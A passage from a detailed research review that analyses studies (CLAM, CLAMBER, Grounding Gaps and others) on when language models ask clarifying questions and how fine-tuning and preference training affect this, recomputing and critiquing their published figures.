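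The appendix does show that a base model can write clarifying questions. When the prompt already indicated that a clarifying question came next, davinci wrote a suitable one for 97% of the ambiguous trivia questions. It did so for 99% and 92% in two parts of CLAQUA, a collection in which a question may refer to either of two people or things. text-davinci-002 scored 84% on the trivia questions, but in an earlier version of the experiment with no worked examples in the prompt. The prompt printed with the davinci results includes two, so the difference doesn't show that davinci was better at this.

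Davinci was less dependable as a simulated user. It gave the right clarification for 98% of the trivia questions but for only 76% and 67% of those in the two parts of CLAQUA. A wrong reply from the simulated user can make a good clarifying question look useless, so near-perfect results on trivia don't guarantee that the method works elsewhere.

### How OpenAI trained text-davinci-002

Even with an ask rate for davinci, the difference between the two models would be hard to interpret. According to OpenAI's model index, text-davinci-002 learned from responses that people had written and from model responses that human labellers had rated 7 out of 7, a procedure OpenAI called FeedME. Many researchers had assumed that OpenAI trained it with RLHF, because OpenAI grouped it with the InstructGPT models and the InstructGPT paper described that method. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post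 on the forum LessWrong, corrects this assumption. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* gives the same account of the training and says that the next version, text-davinci-003, was the one trained with RLHF.

The zero in the table therefore shows that a model can fail to ask clarifying questions even without RLHF, although it doesn't rule out an effect of human preferences. FeedME is supervised fine-tuning, but it uses labellers' ratings to select which model responses become training examples. If labellers gave a clarifying question five out of seven because it didn't answer the request, the model would not be trained on that question.

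Preferences could also have influenced text-davinci-002 indirectly. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, said in reply to a question quoted in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* that the rated responses came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, from base models. He didn't say how OpenAI had trained those models. If some had gone through RLHF, text-davinci-002 may have learned their behavior from those responses.

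The two models also had different starting points. OpenAI's documentation lists text-davinci-002 as built on code-davinci-002, a newer base model than davinci, trained on text and code. Any difference between them could therefore come from the newer base model instead of the fine-tuning.

### Too few examples to learn from

Kuhn and colleagues instead suspected that the training data contained too few clarifying dialogues. That fits davinci's results, since a model might be trained on enough clarifying questions to write one when prompted, but too few to ask one unprompted.

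The paper did not test the conjecture, which would have required counting such dialogues in the training data, or adding some and measuring whether the model then asked clarifying questions more often. It also did not distinguish between pre-training and fine-tuning. If the fine-tuning examples are at fault, a base model might ask more often than its tuned version.

The closest thing to a test that Kuhn and colleagues discuss is an experiment from the same year, *Assistance with Large Language Models*, by Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and Krueger. It fine-tuned a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model on conversations containing ambiguous requests, clarifying questions and final answers. Kuhn and colleagues report that accuracy on ambiguous questions derived from AmbigQA improved only slightly, and that 44.5% of the requests the model treated as clear were ambiguous. So adding examples did not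 by itself teach the model when to ask. However, an improvement is hard to find on AmbigQA because the ambiguity in its questions is often hidden.

### Inferring the task instead of asking

There is better evidence that training examples affect how models handle ambiguity, but it concerns guessing what the user wants rather than asking. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) gave people and models sentences to label X or Y by a rule they had to work out. Suppose "The bear is in the museum" is an X and "The researcher is in the meadow" is a Y. The rule could be about animals or about indoor locations. If "The bear is in the meadow" is then labeled X, the rule must be about animals.

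In one experiment, an instruction stated which of two rules to follow, and the two labelled examples after it fitted both. People labelled the next sentence almost perfectly. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 came close, while davinci and the smaller instruction-tuned models did poorly. Another experiment had no instruction and up to 20 examples. Text-davinci-002 did better than the human participants, but worse than an ideal learner that follows the correct rule as soon as the examples show which one it is. Training with human feedback lowered the accuracy of curie, a smaller GPT-3 model, so it didn't help at every size.

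Tamkin and colleagues describe this as a comparison of models with and without human-feedback training, but it has the same weaknesses as the comparison in the CLAM paper. Text-davinci-002 had a different base model from davinci and was not trained with RLHF. The test also gave no credit for asking. In one condition, the instruction was to output X if the sentence contained a "[category withheld]". A sensible assistant would ask which category, but the only correct outputs were X and Y, so participants and models could only guess, scoring about 50%, except where one rule happened to stand out.

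Their fine-tuning experiment avoids the problem of different base models, because every version started from davinci. They trained it on 272 sets of labelled sentences from four of the six tasks and tested it on the other two. In one version, the training examples at first fit two possible rules, as in the bear and museum example. In the control version, only one feature varied, so the rule was always clear. Training on the ambiguous examples raised davinci to the level of text-davinci-002 on tasks it hadn't seen, while training on the clear ones did not improve it.

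Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples, without preference judgements, was enough to change how a base model dealt with ambiguity. The researchers suggest that text-davinci-002 may have gained its ability similarly, from ambiguous examples in its instruction data. This makes the scarcity explanation for clarifying questions more credible but doesn't confirm it, because davinci learned to infer the rule from further evidence rather than ask about it. A model that has learned to infer well may even ask less, because it has been trained to settle on a reading by itself.

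## CLAMBER: recognising ambiguity and writing the question on request

AmbigQA contains only factual questions, and every ambiguous question in Ambiguous TriviaQA is missing just one piece of information. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *CLAMBER*, assembled about 12,000 requests that cover more kinds of ambiguity. They tested whether chat models recognised ambiguous requests and could write useful questions about them. The models they tested are now old, but other researchers have since run newer ones on the same requests.

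### Eight categories of ambiguity

The benchmark has three dimensions. "Epistemic misalignment" covers requests that clash with what the model knows or contain a contradiction. "Linguistic ambiguity" covers words and references with more than one meaning. "Aleatoric output" covers well-formed requests that omit a detail the answer depends on.

| Dimension | Category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic misalignment | Unfamiliar | "Find the price of Samsung Chromecast" (Google makes the Chromecast) |
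| Epistemic misalignment | Contradiction | Label a sentence by a rule, with examples that fit two rules |
| Linguistic ambiguity | Lexical | "Tell me about the source of Nile" (a river or a board game) |
| Linguistic ambiguity | Semantic | "When did he land on the moon?" |
| Aleatoric output | Whom | "Suggest me some gifts for my mother" |
| Aleatoric output | When | "How many goals did Argentina score in the World Cup?" |
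| Aleatoric output | Where | "Tell me how to reach New York" |
| Aleatoric output | What | "Real name of gwen stacy in spiderman?" (the actress or the character) |

Zhang and colleagues adapted most of the requests from existing collections, including AmbigQA and the sentence-labelling tasks of Tamkin and colleagues, and used GPT-4 to write many of the others. Five language experts checked the data. Two of the paper's authors then reviewed a sample of 400 and judged 92.4% of the labels correct.

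Some of the labels are still debatable. The "unfamiliar" requests are about invented species. One is for the latitude where "inyidiidae" live, which has only one reading, but the model has no information about the animal. In a semantic item labelled ambiguous, Matthew bought Joshua a pizza after he asked for more food, and most readers would assume that Joshua asked. In another item, labelled clear, Matthew made Joshua a pizza before he submitted the order, though either man could have submitted it.

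### Choosing between answering and asking

Zhang and colleagues tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo), Vicuna 13B and three tuned versions of Llama 2. In the plain prompt, they told the model to answer or ask a clarifying question, and to begin with "The answer is" or "The clarifying question is". They used these opening words to record whether the model had classified the request as clear or ambiguous. The test therefore measures whether models ask when invited to, which falls between identifying ambiguity and asking spontaneously.

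A second prompt had the model analyse the ambiguity before choosing. A third included one ambiguous and one clear example, and a fourth combined the examples with the analysis.

| Model | Plain prompt: accuracy | Plain prompt: F1 | Analysis: accuracy | Examples: accuracy | Both: accuracy | Average accuracy | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 50.62% | 39.97 | 54.75% | 50.25% | 53.50% | 52.28% | 44.99 |
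| Llama 2 13B Instruct | 45.66% | 43.64 | 45.57% | 47.13% | 45.97% | 46.08% | 44.56 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 55.47% | 50.99 | 50.97% | 46.56% | 52.19% | 51.30% | 42.01 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 50.37% | 34.27 | 53.06% | 46.66% | 54.93% | 51.26% | 39.91 |
| ChatGPT | 54.34% | 53.45 | 57.38% | 51.66% | 53.60% | 54.25% | 52.77 |

ChatGPT did best, but only slightly better than chance. Analysing the request first helped it a little. Giving it two examples made it worse, and it needed about 12 to beat its score without any.

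### How 50% accuracy can hide a constant answer

Llama 2 70B's accuracy of 50.37% looks like the result of guessing. Its F1 of 34.27 indicates something different.

F1 combines two quantities for each label. Precision is the share of a model's uses of the label that are right, and recall is the share of requests deserving the label that receive it. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and the macro F1 is the average over both labels. (Zhang and colleagues say they used weighted F1, which comes to the same thing when the set is balanced.)

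By the paper's counts per category, the test set has 1,600 ambiguous requests and 1,600 clear ones. A program that called every request ambiguous would be correct half the time, for an accuracy of 50%. Its precision on the label "ambiguous" would be 50% and its recall 100%, which gives an F1 of 66.7. Its F1 on "clear", a label it never uses, would be 0. Averaging the two gives a macro F1 of 33.3. A program that guessed by coin toss would also have an accuracy of 50%, but its macro F1 would be about 50.

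Llama 2 70B's two scores are very close to those of the constant program. They are consistent with the model labelling about 1,598 of the ambiguous requests correctly but only about 14 of the clear ones. These counts are approximate because the published scores are averages over three wordings of the prompt.

A program that called everything clear would also score 50% and 33.3, so the overall results don't show which label the model favoured. The results by category show that it favoured "ambiguous". On the four aleatoric categories, each with 200 ambiguous requests and the same 800 clear ones, Llama 2 70B scored 21%. Always answering "ambiguous" would score 20%, and always answering "clear" would score 80%.

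So when the prompt offered the option, Llama 2 70B asked a question about almost everything. It wouldn't necessarily ask too much in ordinary use, though. Some of the models Su and Cardie tested also labelled too many inputs as ambiguous, yet almost never asked a question unprompted.

A low macro F1 is still a useful sign that a model may be relying heavily on one label. Qwen2.5-3B appears to have done so in *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), where it identified ambiguity with 58% accuracy but had a macro F1 of only 39.

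ChatGPT used both labels but often applied them wrongly. With two examples, it scored 63–69% on the aleatoric categories, where a program that never asked would score 80%. Zhang and colleagues describe this performance as excellent because most of the other models scored far less. The published accuracies and F1 scores imply that ChatGPT asked about roughly 25% of the clear requests, compared with 43% of those with missing personal details, 27% in the "what" category, 25% of those with a missing time and 15% of those with a missing place. Only the rate for missing personal details is much higher than the rate for clear requests, and ChatGPT may have been matching the ambiguous example in the published prompt, a request for Mother's Day gift ideas that also lacks personal details.

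### The contradiction category and the training explanation

ChatGPT did worst on contradictions, a category with 200 ambiguous and 200 clear requests. When given two examples, it was 39% accurate, which is 244 errors. Zhang and colleagues report that 81.97% of these errors, or 200, were ambiguous requests that it treated as clear, so ChatGPT missed every ambiguous request. In the other 44 errors, it asked questions about clear requests.

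Zhang and colleagues suggest that SFT and RLHF caused this by compelling ChatGPT to answer every request. Their experiment can't support that explanation because it includes no base model and doesn't compare ChatGPT before and after either stage of training. Even if the training did cause the failure, the results wouldn't show how much was due to the example responses and how much to the preference judgements.

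The other results also fit the explanation poorly. A model that had to answer everything would not have asked questions in response to 44 clear requests in the same category. Llama 2 70B made the opposite error, even though Meta also trained its Llama 2 chat models with SFT and RLHF.

Three of the models appear to share a base, Llama 2 13B. Vicuna and the Instruct version had only supervised fine-tuning, while the Chat version also had RLHF. With the plain prompt, the models' scores imply that the Chat version asked questions more often than the Instruct version and less often than Vicuna. It asked in response to about 86% of ambiguous requests and 75% of clear ones, compared with about 65% and 73% for the Instruct version and 93% and 92% for Vicuna. If RLHF suppressed questions, the Chat version should have asked least. But this is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the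 three models learned from different example responses.

The wording of the contradiction requests offers a simpler explanation. The clear version of each request states the rule. The ambiguous version names two possible rules and tells the model to infer from the examples which applies, then output "X" or "Y". A model that follows these instructions will pick a rule and answer. Tamkin and colleagues wrote the original tasks to test that kind of inference.

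### How good the questions were

For the second task, three annotators marked whether each clarifying question would help resolve the ambiguity. Averaged over the four prompts, 50% of ChatGPT's questions were helpful, compared with 34–36% for Vicuna and the two Llama 2 chat models and 23% for Llama 2 13B Instruct. ChatGPT's share rose from 46% with the plain prompt to 53% with examples and analysis, although the same examples had not made it better at deciding when to ask.

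These scores probably don't measure only how well a model writes questions. The published prompts allow the model to answer instead of asking, and a response without a question counts as an error. A model that wrote good questions but often answered instead would therefore score poorly.

Zhang and colleagues also took 50 of ChatGPT's failures from each category and sorted all 400 into four types:

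| Error | The request | What ChatGPT wrote | What the reference question asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong aspect | The dry mass of a seed of "Dicent canadensis" | Whether the user wants the average or the mass of one particular seed | Whether the name is a misspelling |
| Under-specified | The impact of being thrown | "Being thrown in what context or situation?" | Whether "thrown" is physical or means confused |
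| Over-specified | The steps to purchase a new pair of shoes | Which specific steps the user means | Whether the user wants to buy online or offline |
| Generation error | Symptoms of someone who is "moped" | A single "#" | Whether "moped" is a mood or a motorbike |

In the aleatoric categories, an average of 52% of the failed questions were about the wrong aspect. In the other categories, most were under-specified or over-specified. The grading seems strict in places. For example, a user could easily answer the question about being thrown, even if a choice between two meanings would be quicker to answer.

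*ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) used a language model to grade clarifying questions from 0 to 5 and checked the grades against human ones. As in earlier work, stronger models consistently wrote better questions, while smaller ones such as Llama 3.1 8B did much worse. The models handled explicitly missing information more reliably than unstated intentions.

### Newer models on the same requests

In *CLAIM*, Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026) ran seven newer models on CLAMBER, along with several models trained to decide when to ask. The paper's F1 scores can't be compared with those from 2024. Many are higher than the corresponding accuracy, which is impossible for a macro F1 on a balanced set, so they must be for the "ambiguous" label alone. A program that always asks would score 66.7 by that measure.

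The two middle columns below show the ask rate and the needless-ask rate, calculated from accuracy and this F1. For the last column, another language model judged whether the question was about the same missing detail as the reference question.

| Model | Accuracy | Ask rate | Needless-ask rate | Question about the reference detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 56% | 47% | 33% |
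| Qwen3-8B | 53.1% | 65% | 59% | 28% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.3% | 66% | 42% | 44% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.8% | 69% | 54% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.0% | 50% | 32% | 53% |
| QwQ-32B | 57.9% | 60% | 44% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58.2% | 71% | 55% | 61% |
| ClariLM (trained to ask) | 64.2% | 75% | 46% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after SFT on when to ask | 62.0% | 63% | 39% | 62% |
| The same model after reinforcement learning (CLAIM) | 65.2% | 74% | 44% | 64% |

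Models have improved modestly since ChatGPT's 54.25%. The best general model, Qwen3-14B, reached 62.3%, and the larger Qwen3-32B did worse. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before responding, were no better at deciding when to ask, but they wrote more questions that matched the reference than Qwen3-14B did. Deciding when to ask and writing the question therefore seem to be partly separate skills. All seven general models came out in 2024 or 2025, and the leading models of 2026 may do better.

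The prompts in these tests very likely offered models the choice of asking, as those of Zhang and colleagues did. The needless-ask rates of 32–59% are far above anything in the AmbigQA studies, where models were not invited to ask. Yang and colleagues nevertheless describe the tests as measuring the models' default behaviour.

In *Semantic Volume*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 20 variants of each CLAMBER request. They measured ambiguity by how widely the variants differed in meaning, instead of asking a model whether the request was ambiguous. The method was only slightly more accurate than ChatGPT, at 58.0% against 57.3%. The F1 scores they list are further apart, at 69.1 for the method and 56.9 for ChatGPT, but they aren't comparable because the first must be for the "ambiguous" label alone, while the second is the macro F1 from 2024.

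Recent models also have trouble recognising ambiguity outside CLAMBER. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, asked Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B directly whether questions from two text collections were ambiguous. Using the probability of "yes" as a score, they found an area under the ROC curve of 0.50–0.55, where 0.5 is chance. This measure doesn't depend on how readily a model says "yes", so a bias toward one label can't explain the result. *Correct-Detect* (2025) tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on the pronoun sentences from which CLAMBER took its semantic category. With two different prompts, o3 detected 73% and 84% of the ambiguous cases but gave the right answer in only 42% and 36% of the clear ones.

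Models' internal activations also contain limited information about the kind of ambiguity. In *TIPS*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the activations of eight open-weight models to sort CLAMBER requests into nine classes. The average macro F1 was 39.4, compared with 78.6 for separating ambiguous from clear questions on AmbigQA.

### Training a model to ask

The last two rows of the table come closest to comparing training stages on CLAMBER. Yang and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already tuned as an assistant, and fine-tuned it on about 10,000 synthetic examples. They decided which requests needed a question by checking whether five different models gave conflicting answers and having another model judge whether information was missing.

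They then trained the model with reinforcement learning. The model wrote four responses to each request, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely. The score rewarded agreement with the decision in the synthetic data, among other things, and involved no human preferences.

Supervised fine-tuning raised sensitivity (d′) from about 0.24 to 0.61, and reinforcement learning raised it to about 0.80. Reinforcement learning also gave the model a stronger bias toward asking, moving the criterion from −0.03 to −0.25. So reinforcement learning doesn't inherently discourage clarifying questions, although we can't tell from this experiment what a reward based on people's preferences would do.

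The choice of fine-tuning examples mattered too. When Yang and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model on IN3, a collection of mostly vague task instructions, it scored 90% on IN3's own test but only 56% on CLAMBER. A model that always asked would have scored 88% on IN3, so the 90% is little evidence that the model had learned when a question was needed.

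## Grounding acts: following one model through fine-tuning and preference training

None of the studies on AmbigQA, ClariQ or CLAMBER measured how often the same model asks questions before and after preference tuning. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) came much closer in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*. They fine-tuned a model and then preference-tuned it, saved ten copies during each stage, and had every copy write replies in existing human conversations. They concluded that supervised fine-tuning doesn't improve grounding and that preference tuning harms it. Their results support a narrower claim that mostly isn't about clarifying questions, although researchers often cite the study as evidence that preference tuning makes models ask fewer questions.

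### Clarification, follow-up and acknowledgement

Linguists call the knowledge and assumptions that two speakers share "common ground" and the moves that establish it "grounding acts." Shaikh and colleagues counted three of these acts. A clarification checks what the other person meant. For example, when a student of English says she is the leader of her class, like a president or mayor, her teacher asks, "Oh, like a head girl?" A follow-up asks for more about something the speaker has already understood, such as whether someone who is changing jobs is happy about the new position. An acknowledgement is a message, such as "I see," that only signals understanding.

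The paper suggests telling the two kinds of question apart by putting "O.K." in front of the question. "O.K., are you happy about the new position?" sounds natural because "O.K." signals understanding. "O.K., do you mean the new position?" sounds odd, so the question is probably a clarification.

Neither the follow-up nor the clarification category quite matches the clarifying questions in the earlier studies. In one support chat, a person says they have no close friends because they don't trust people, and the supporter asks whether they mean family or people in general. Shaikh and colleagues class this as a follow-up, although the answer would settle what "people" meant. In another chat, someone says they ended a relationship after being cheated on, and the supporter repeats this back and asks if it is right. The paper classes this as a clarification, although the message had only one plausible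 reading.

### Writing the expert's next turn

The conversations came from three collections. In Emotional Support Conversations (ESConv), people discuss their problems with crowd workers who had taken a tutorial on giving support. The Teacher-Student Chatroom Corpus contains one-to-one English lessons. In Persuasion for Good, one crowd worker tries to persuade another to donate to a charity. The researchers took 100 conversations from each collection and cut them to 22, 92 and 20 messages respectively.

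Each conversation has a human expert, who is the supporter, the teacher or the persuader. At each of the expert's turns, the researchers gave a model the conversation so far and a brief instruction, such as to role-play a therapist, and the model wrote the next message. The conversation history always contained the expert's real messages instead of the model's, so every model faced the same situations as the expert. But the history also included the answers to any questions the expert had asked earlier, which may have left the model with less to ask about.

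GPT-4 then labelled each message with its main act, if it had one. It did well on messages that the researchers had labelled by hand, with an average F1 of 0.85 for clarifications. However, that test included only 32 clarifications, five of them from support chats. People had written them all, so the test doesn't show how accurately GPT-4 labels messages from models.

The table shows the share of turns containing each act for people and for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The last column is Cohen's kappa, which measures how closely the model matched the person in which turns contained the act, corrected for chance.

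| Conversations | Act | People | GPT-3.5 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | Follow-up | 27.87% | 10.78% | 0.12 |
| Emotional support | Acknowledgement | 12.90% | 1.05% | 0.03 |
| Emotional support | Clarification | 3.05% | 0% | 0 |
| English lessons | Follow-up | 12.04% | 11.56% | 0.17 |
| English lessons | Acknowledgement | 16.59% | 5.68% | 0.18 |
| English lessons | Clarification | 3.77% | 0.57% | 0.00 |
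| Persuasion | Follow-up | 8.18% | 1.66% | 0.03 |
| Persuasion | Acknowledgement | 6.11% | 1.80% | 0.26 |
| Persuasion | Clarification | 0.28% | 0% | 0 |

GPT-3.5 almost never asked clarifying questions, but people didn't ask them often either. The paper reports that models' messages are 77.5% less likely than people's to contain a grounding act. This headline figure averages the reductions for the three acts, including 64.3% for follow-ups. However, the rates in the table give a follow-up reduction of only about 50%. In the English lessons, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions almost as often as the teachers did.

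Part of the gap in acknowledgements comes from the counting rule. GPT-3.5 often wrote something like "I can understand why that would make you feel down" and then gave advice, so the message didn't count as an acknowledgement.

The researchers also read 160 turns where a person had used a grounding act and the model had not, and could classify 132 of them. The model had failed to acknowledge what the person said in 44% of those 132 and had missed a follow-up in 39%. The person had asked a question to resolve an ambiguity in only ten. The study therefore provides little evidence about how models treat ambiguous requests, and its data can't be used to calculate an ask rate because nobody sorted the turns into ambiguous and clear ones. The researchers acknowledge that conversations between crowd workers may differ from real use, and they later studied real chat logs.

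### Asking less and asking at different points

Kappa measures whether a model asks at the same points as people, so a model can ask exactly as often as they do and still have a kappa of 0. Its kappa can also fall while it asks more, if the extra questions come at turns where people didn't ask.

Nearly all the published clarification rates for models in the support chats are close to multiples of 0.116%, which implies about 860 supporter turns. People therefore clarified about 26 times, and most of the models fewer than ten times, so one or two turns can change kappa considerably.

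To find out how much agreement to expect, Shaikh and colleagues gave 50 of the support conversations to pairs of therapists and counsellors, who each wrote the next message independently. Kappa was 0.36 for follow-ups, 0.29 for acknowledgements and 0.48 for clarifications, all well above GPT-3.5's agreement with the original supporters. But the two sets of messages contained only four clarifications in total. Kappa would be 0.48 if one set had three, the other had one, and they coincided once. The human standard for clarification therefore probably rests on a single match, and the researchers warn that it may be too high.

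Using a person's clarifications as the standard is also open to a more basic objection. In *It Couldn’t Help but Overhear*, Madureira and Schlangen doubt that models trained on transcripts can properly reproduce the way people check their understanding. They argue that such models are like people overhearing a conversation, who can only guess at what the speakers mean. A teacher asks "Do you mean 121 is not formal?" because she isn't sure what her student meant, and another teacher might have understood. A model may likewise have a good reason to ask at a different turn.

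Shaikh and colleagues then tried to close the gap by prompting GPT-3.5 to ask clarification questions to check its understanding or resolve an ambiguity, to ask follow-ups, and to acknowledge what the person said, without overdoing any of these. The share of support turns with a follow-up rose from 10.76% to 42.32%, about 1.5 times the rate for people. The share with a clarification question rose from zero to 1.16%, or about ten turns.

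Agreement on follow-ups improved more than the paper suggests in describing the improvement in agreement as minimal. Kappa rose from 0.12 to 0.26, with 95% confidence intervals that don't overlap. The model asked too many follow-ups, but it got better at asking them where people did. For clarifications, kappa fell from 0 to −0.02, which implies that none of the model's ten or so coincided with a person's. This result fits random placement, although the paper calls it significantly worse than chance. If the model had placed ten clarifications at random among 860 turns, it would have missed all 26 of the people's about three times in four. There are too few cases to say more.

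### Ten checkpoints of fine-tuning and ten of preference tuning

The researchers first looked for the effect of training by comparing OpenAI's models. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which OpenAI trained in a similar way to the older text-davinci models, asked follow-ups in 29% of support turns, about as often as people. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in 11% and GPT-4 in 12%. All three rarely asked for clarification. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct did so in about one turn, GPT-3.5 Turbo in none and GPT-4 in about three. Because these models differ in many undisclosed ways, the researchers then trained their own.

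The researchers started with Mistral 7B, an open-weight base model, and followed the recipe for Zephyr, a chat model built on it. For SFT, they trained the model on three passes through UltraChat, a collection of synthetic conversations. For preference tuning, they used DPO with three passes through UltraFeedback, a collection of synthetic preference judgements. They saved ten evenly spaced checkpoints during each stage and had each one write the supporter's turns in the ESConv conversations.

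During SFT, kappa did not correlate significantly with the amount of training for any grounding act. During DPO, kappa fell as training went on, with statistically significant correlations of −0.70 for follow-ups, −0.89 for acknowledgements and −0.78 for clarifications.

A correlation of −0.78 means the fall was fairly steady but doesn't measure its size. The ten checkpoints came from a single training run, each developing from the one before, so they are not ten independent tests. The researchers also began DPO from the SFT checkpoint with the highest kappa. Some of that checkpoint's lead was probably luck, which any further training would tend to undo.

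The paper's results for the SFT and DPO models, with 95% confidence intervals, give a better idea of the size of the change:

| Act | SFT: share of turns | DPO: share of turns | SFT: kappa | DPO: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up | 20.03% ± 3.1 | 15.99% ± 2.7 | 0.18 ± 0.08 | 0.15 ± 0.08 |
| Acknowledgement | 12.08% ± 3.4 | 19.11% ± 4.1 | 0.27 ± 0.10 | 0.19 ± 0.08 |
| Clarification | 0.47% ± 0.5 | 0.93% ± 0.8 | 0.12 ± 0.16 | 0.10 ± 0.13 |

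The DPO model clarified about twice as often as the SFT model, but this isn't good evidence of an increase because the intervals overlap and the counts are only about eight turns and four. If GPT-4 wrongly labelled one in 200 of the other turns as a clarification, that would add four to the count. The table also doesn't show that DPO reduced clarifications.

The kappas for clarification are also almost the same, and the counts suggest why the DPO model's is lower. Both values are consistent with a model that clarified at about two of the turns where people did. The SFT model would then have clarified at two other turns and the DPO model at six. On these figures, the DPO model still matched people's clarifications as often as the SFT model did, and its kappa fell because it added a few at turns where people did not clarify.

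Of the three acts, only follow-ups became less frequent. The share of turns with at least one act rose from 32.6% to 36.0%, because acknowledgements increased by more than follow-ups fell. This contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that training on preference data reduces grounding acts.

The SFT model asked clarifying questions only about a sixth as often as people did, so most of the shortfall existed before DPO began. The paper gives no results for Mistral 7B before fine-tuning, so it isn't clear whether the shortfall came from pre-training or SFT.

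### A base model that clarified as often as people

In an appendix, Shaikh and colleagues ran the same test on four versions of Llama 7B from a set of models called Archangel: the base model, an SFT version, and two versions trained further, one with DPO and one with PPO. PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is the algorithm developers usually use for RLHF. The training data came from people and included conversations from OpenAssistant, votes on Reddit comments, and HH-RLHF, a collection of judgements that Anthropic gathered.

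| Version of Llama 7B | Follow-up | Acknowledgement | Clarification | Kappa for follow-up | Kappa for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 15.59% | 15.28% | 3.01% | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| SFT | 15.21% | 16.73% | 2.24% | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| SFT, then DPO | 11.21% | 16.11% | 2.11% | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| SFT, then PPO | 12.12% | 14.05% | 2.58% | 0.13 | 0.07 |

The base model asked clarifying questions in 3.01% of turns, almost exactly the human rate. This is evidence against the idea that models rarely ask because their pre-training text contains too few clarifying questions. But base models are best at continuing transcripts, and the transcript often included the supporter's earlier questions, which the model could imitate. It might behave differently if someone sent it an ambiguous request on its own.

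The largest drop in clarifications came with SFT. DPO lowered the rate slightly further, while the PPO version clarified more often than the SFT model. According to the paper, PPO reduced the rate of grounding acts by 7.0% on average. That is the average of a 20% drop in follow-ups, a 16% drop in acknowledgements and a 15% rise in clarifications. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these models, but if there were again about 860 turns, the four rates correspond to roughly 26, 19, 18 and 22 clarifications, and differences this small could easily be due to chance.

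Kappa for clarification fell by more than half after either kind of preference tuning. By the same calculation, the SFT model clarified at about four of the same turns as people, and the two preference-tuned models at about two. A difference of two turns is weak evidence that preference tuning made the models worse at judging when to clarify.

The PPO version also can't show much about RLHF, in which a model normally learns from new responses that it writes during training. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), who created the Archangel models, instead trained this version on a fixed set of responses. They gave each preferred response a reward of +1 and each rejected one a reward of −1, without using a reward model, and they say that calling this PPO is somewhat imprecise.

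The SFT examples were a subset of the preferred responses, so a drop between the base model and the SFT model could come partly from people's preferences, as with text-davinci-002.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also found that preference tuning barely improved response quality over SFT alone in models of up to 7 billion parameters. If the training had little effect on these models overall, preference tuning might still affect how often larger models ask clarifying questions.

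The evidence on follow-ups is more consistent. Follow-ups fell by 20% after DPO in Mistral, 26% after DPO in Llama and 20% with the PPO variant. The base models and preference data differed, so this is the study's best evidence that preference tuning reduces questions. It is also relevant to underspecified requests, because some questions that Shaikh and colleagues classed as follow-ups ask for a detail the supporter needed.

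### Questions in the preference data

To explain the decline, the researchers searched the training data for questions in the assistant's responses. In UltraChat, 11.83% of samples contained one. In UltraFeedback, questions appeared in 13.77% of preferred responses and 18.35% of rejected ones. This difference is statistically significant (χ² = 484), but the statistic implies a comparison of roughly 62,000 pairs, where even a small gap would be significant. Of the responses that contained a question, about 43% were the preferred one in their pair, compared with the 50% expected if questions made no difference.

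The search counted every question, including rhetorical questions, offers of further help and quizzes that the user had asked for. The comparison does not separate clarifying questions from these or show whether the requests were ambiguous. It also does not adjust for the length of the responses or for which model wrote them. If weaker models asked more questions of any kind and also gave worse answers, questions would appear more often in rejected responses even if the judge had no objection to them.

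The preferences in UltraFeedback come from GPT-4, not from people. According to *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025), four models, picked at random from a pool of 17, responded to each instruction. GPT-4 then scored each response for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. *UltraFeedback* (2023) reports that GPT-4 scored all four responses at once so that it could compare them. A clarifying question would usually have been compared with three attempts at a full answer, on criteria that include following the instruction.

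Human judgements show a similar pattern. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) looked for the differences between responses that predict which one people choose. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between paired responses. This is a small neural network that breaks data down into a limited number of features. GPT-5 described each feature in words, and a regression estimated its effect on people's choices, controlling for response length.

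In HH-RLHF, the feature "giving direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions" appeared in 24% of pairs and raised a response's chance of winning by about seven percentage points. A related feature, expressing uncertainty or deflecting instead of answering directly, lowered it by 14 points. So the preference against questions in UltraFeedback is probably not just a peculiarity of GPT-4, and it doesn't arise only because responses that ask questions are shorter.

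These are correlations, and Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure that the features caused people's choices. They also did not separate requests that needed a clarifying question from those that didn't. Someone who rejects a needless question in favour of good advice has made a sensible choice, and a model could in principle learn when a question is needed. Movva and colleagues warn that it may instead learn to avoid expressing any uncertainty.

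The training data for the Llama models also included HH-RLHF, yet the DPO version asked clarifying questions only slightly less often than the SFT model, and the PPO version asked them more often. A preference against clarifying questions in the data evidently doesn't guarantee that the trained model will ask clearly fewer of them.

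## Reddit questions: three model families before and after tuning

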